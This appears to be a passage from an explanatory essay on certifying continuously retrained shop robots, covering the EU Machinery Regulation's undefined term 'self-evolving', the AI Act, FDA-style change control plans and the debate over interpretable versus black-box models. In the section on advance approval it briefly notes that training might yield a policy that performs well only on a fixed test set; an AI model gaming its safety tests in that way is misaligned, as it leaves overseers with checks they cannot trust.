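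Measuring the distance to a person is harder to verify than the rule. A laser scanner can measure distance, but a camera system that recognises people usually relies on a neural network. DGUV Forum (2025), a German workplace-safety journal, reports that classical methods cannot rigorously prove an AI system safe. UNM's experts also knew of no AI system that performed a safety function validated by proven methods. DGUV Test, a German testing organisation, requires that continuously learning systems not dangerously influence safety functions. A maker that uses a neural network to detect people therefore has good reason to freeze it at release, but it is unclear how European law treats a frozen network.

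### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but it does not define self-evolving behaviour. If the phrase covers a person detector that no longer learns after release, its maker can't self-certify it, and the requirement to keep a one-year record of safety decisions probably applies too. Otherwise, a maker could avoid both duties by ending the learning before release.

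On the narrow reading, a system counts only if it can still change. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation by the lawyers Launer and Karrasch (2026), excludes a system that has finished training and no longer develops. Recital 55 in the Regulation's preamble supports this reading by excluding software that cannot learn or evolve. The Regulation also requires a maker's risk assessment to cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests that the evolution happens after sale.

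On the broad reading, a system qualifies if it acquired its behaviour by learning. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the risk comes from behaviour nobody programmed, whether or not the learning continues. It adds that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters, so under the narrow reading the rule would exclude most of them. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming them, and it would gain business from more compulsory testing. UNM's experts reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold that an AI system cannot train and work at the same time, so "AI" in the Regulation must mean a trained model in use. That premise fits a single machine better than a fleet, whose robots work while a server trains the next version.

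The recital does not settle the matter, because it excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and that engineers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. In *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association, Gorenflos López (2025) points out that many systems lie between this description and its opposite. A frozen VLA is one of them, since it can't learn but can attempt tasks that nobody programmed.

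The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but it creates a loophole. The maker of robot 7 could argue that the robot never learns, because the server does the learning and the robot only loads finished versions. A court could reply that the robot's behaviour still evolves, whichever computer does the training.

Official guidance has not resolved the dispute. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had released four chapters of its guide by November 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding in any case. The bodies that carry out the assessments did agree, in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation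 (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), that when a machine contains such a system, they assess only that system, not the whole machine. A cautious maker could therefore have a frozen detector assessed without submitting the entire robot.

The AI Act uses a different test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. Their example is software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. Robot 7's policy might also meet that test. If it does, its high-risk status again depends on the Machinery Regulation's test for outside assessment, and so partly on what "self-evolving" means.

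### Approving changes in advance

No regulator could assess 96 versions a day one by one. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets the limits of future changes, along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must not release it. A plan may include both automatic updates and changes that apply at only one site.

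The FDA's rules do not cover shop robots, but a similar plan could work for them. The plan might let the server retrain only the action expert, and only for restocking. Before each release, the server would run the new version on 1,500 recorded scenes of crowded shelves and reject it if any commanded path went through a bottle. At 190 milliseconds each, the replays would take just under five minutes, so every version would arrive one refresh late. Passing every scene would suggest a failure rate below about 0.2% in similar scenes. The maker would have to keep replacing the scenes, or training might produce a policy that did well only on the test.

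The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), a change is not a substantial modification, and so needs no new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Under the omnibus law, this rule does not apply directly to machinery.

The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. If a manufacturer declares that it foresees "improved restocking" so that it can treat every new habit as planned, its risk assessment must cover the foreseeable hazards of that evolution. The Regulation separately forbids changes to settings or rules, including those the machine generates while learning, that could lead to hazardous situations. An unforeseen habit is a substantial modification only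 if it also creates a hazard or increases a risk, and requires certain kinds of new protective measures, such as an added guard that involves changing the safety control system.

Advance approval would give investigators of robot 7 a list of the tests that version 66 should have passed. If version 66 had passed them all, the investigators could look for what was unusual about the scene at 14:32. They would still need to find out why the policy made the robot swing left.

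### Simpler models or better tests

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it.

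Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. One of her examples is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial model that may use more than 130 factors. She reasons that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She would therefore bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well.

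Whether readable rules can make a robot explainable depends largely on its inputs. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate neural networks. They proved that one tree never lost a simple version of the video game Pong. But that tree received a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. Robot 7 receives camera images, so something has to find the bottle in them before any readable rule can apply. If a neural network does that, the mistake that needs explaining may be in the network rather than in the rules.

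Defenders of large policies point to their performance in unfamiliar settings. *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind's early VLA, succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its much smaller predecessor, RT-1. RT-1 was also a neural network, so the comparison does not show that an interpretable policy must do worse. Still, nobody seems to have built an interpretable policy that can restock a shop from camera images and natural-language instructions. Rudin's rule would allow a large policy where no equally good simple one exists.

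Her argument is stronger for the parts of a robot that protect people. A rule based on distance is simple and checkable, and a robot can follow it without understanding bottles. KAN (2021), a German commission on workplace safety and standards, made a related point about relying on machine learning to keep people away from moving parts. It observed that designers often cannot satisfactorily explain a complex learned system's behaviour, even afterwards.

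Her objection to separate explanations also applies less to the carton test than to a written summary, because the test reruns the policy itself and is not meant to describe all of it.

Others think explanations matter less than results. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. London would judge an AI system by careful tests of its accuracy and reliability for a particular use. A customer would probably rather meet a robot that almost never knocks bottles over than one that often knocks them over but explains why well.

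Unlike an aspirin tablet, a robot that keeps learning changes after its trial. To show with 95% confidence that one version knocks over a bottle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, the maker needs 2,995 attempts with no bottle knocked over. If each attempt takes five minutes, sixteen robots need almost 16 hours, or about two shop days. A monthly release leaves enough time for that test, but if the server replaces each version after five minutes, the robots can make only about 16 attempts with it.
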